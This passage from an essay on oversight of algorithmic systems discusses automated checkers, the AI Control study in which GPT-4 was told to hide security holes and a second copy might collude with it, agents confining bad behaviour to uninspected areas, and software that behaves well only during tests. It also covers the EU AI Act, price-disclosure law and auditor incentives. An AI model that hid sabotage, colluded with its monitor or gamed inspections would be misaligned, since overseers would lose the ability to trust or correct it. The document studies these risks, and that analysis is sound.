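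Little is lost when a good automated checker replaces a tired person, as long as both can recognise the faults. The danger is a trick that the checker never recognises, because someone who finds one can use it every time. A person who catches only 5% of dangerous commands, the rate among Anthropic's testers late in a session, has a 92% chance of stopping at least one of 50 attempts, and one catch may be enough to expose the trick and get the checker repaired. This calculation optimistically assumes that the reviewer has an independent 5% chance of catching each attempt, but a disguise that fools her once may fool her every time. Still, it suggests a reason to keep some people looking even when the machine is much better on average.

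If people leave all the inspection to an automated checker, they depend on it as they once depended on the system it checks. They lose practice at finding faults and have no independent way to tell whether the checker has got worse. The system under inspection may also adapt. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent able to predict what an overseer is unlikely to inspect could confine its problematic behaviour to those areas. The same reasoning applies to automated overseers, which may be easier to predict because they treat similar cases alike.

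In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues tested whether machine checkers could catch a model that was hiding what it did. They instructed GPT-4 to hide security holes in code it was writing. A weaker model that they considered trustworthy picked out the most suspicious code for a small number of human audits, and in some versions rewrote it. This worked considerably better than simpler precautions. They also tried a second copy of GPT-4 as the checker, which was better at spotting the holes but might have colluded with the first. To prevent this, they mixed in code with known security holes, so they could catch a checker that let those holes pass. The models are now old, so the paper is more useful for its method than as an estimate of how well the method would work today.

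Who supplies the checker matters as much as how capable it is. The owner of the shopping assistant could offer a second program that certifies its recommendations, but he earns the same commission whichever program the customer trusts. A rival company would look harder for faults, but it would profit from exaggerating them. A supplier paid by customers has a better incentive, unless manufacturers pay it too. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a person who oversees an agent should not benefit when its output is approved, and the same rule makes sense for checking software and the company that supplies it. Two assistants built on the same model may also miss the same problems, even if their owners compete.

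### Laws that require a person, or a notice

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, education, welfare and policing. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice anomalies, interpret their output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

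These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect in July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An ordinary shopping assistant would not normally count as high-risk.

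Awareness is a weak defence. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine knew that one message was not enough to diagnose a fire. The power to override the machine is more valuable, especially to a benefits clerk who can see that a claim is valid. But anyone with that power also needs time, information and an employer who won't punish them for slowing things down. Gaube and colleagues add that human oversight can introduce errors and biases, so even a reviewer who has all of these may sometimes replace a good decision with a worse one.

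In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies then make matters worse, because a government can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and can blame that official when things go wrong. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could review that case before the algorithm went into use.

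In the Horizon case, this requirement would have forced the Post Office to show that its investigators could tell a software error from a theft, which it could not have done. But requiring strict proof might also block systems that are imperfect but better than the officials they would replace. A reviewer with the power to override a system can also be worth having even if she misses most errors, because people harmed by the system can appeal to her. Green's argument is strongest against governments that treat the reviewer's presence as proof of safety and never measure what she catches.

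Under New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, a business that uses a customer's personal data to set her price must display this notice near the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The act took effect in November 2025, after a judge dismissed a retailers' lawsuit. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 for each violation. Insurers and some financial companies are exempt.

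A customer learns from the notice that the shop used her data to set the price, which she could not have found out from her own screen. She doesn't learn which data it used or whether she is paying more than other people. If she sees the notice on only one site, she might try a competitor. If it appears on every site, it gives her no reason to prefer one to another, and she may come to see it as one more thing she dislikes and can't change. Shops might stop personalising prices to avoid displaying the notice, which would also help customers who never read it.

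Research on other disclosures gives reason for doubt. A "Sponsored" label made little difference to the readers who chose e-books with a persuasive chatbot. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it at closer range. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When the experimenters disclosed this, the advisers exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt the other person had been warned. The estimators allowed for the bias, but not enough, and did worse than those who hadn't been told about it. Shoppers in New York may react differently, since they see a price rather than advice from a person. Still, this is one of the few experiments here in which someone profited from the other person's mistake.

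### Checking on everyone's behalf

A customer who sees only her own price can't tell whether others are charged less, so someone else has to compare prices across many customers. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the person who corrects individual outputs from those who monitor a system across many decisions, over days or weeks, and can have it redesigned. Monitoring can reveal, for example, unfair treatment of a group that may not be visible in any single decision. Groundwork Collaborative compared prices from outside the company by collecting volunteers' screenshots, and the FTC can order companies to hand over their data. Such audits also protect customers who have lost the skill to check for themselves.

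The auditor's own interests matter too. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Those firms routinely reported readings just inside the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied, and the factories then cut their pollution. The trial involved no algorithm, but the factories had a strong interest in concealment, so it is better evidence about exploiters than any of the flight simulator studies.

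Software can also be designed to behave well only during inspections. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and run cleanly during them. Researchers helped expose this by measuring cars on ordinary roads, where some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Auditors of shopping assistants should likewise use real customers' accounts with long histories, because an assistant's owner can spot a new account that compares products without buying any.

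One driver's records can't show whether an app offers her less than others for similar trips, but a union that collects hundreds of drivers' records can look for a pattern. Unions can also support drivers who go to court for information. In April 2023, in cases brought with union support, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and Ola to tell the drivers more about automated decisions that affected them. Journalists can pool evidence for people who have no union, as a computing magazine did when it put seven subpostmasters' stories side by side.

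Pooled checking may help restore concern as well as attention. In Bigman and colleagues' experiments, people were as angry at a biased program as at a biased person once they knew that the program's makers were sexist. An audit that names the managers who sold places on a list will therefore probably provoke more anger than one that reports an irregularity in the ranking. Pooled checking also requires little from resigned people, who already want someone else to act. A public success, such as the end of Instacart's price tests, gives them some reason to think that objecting can work.
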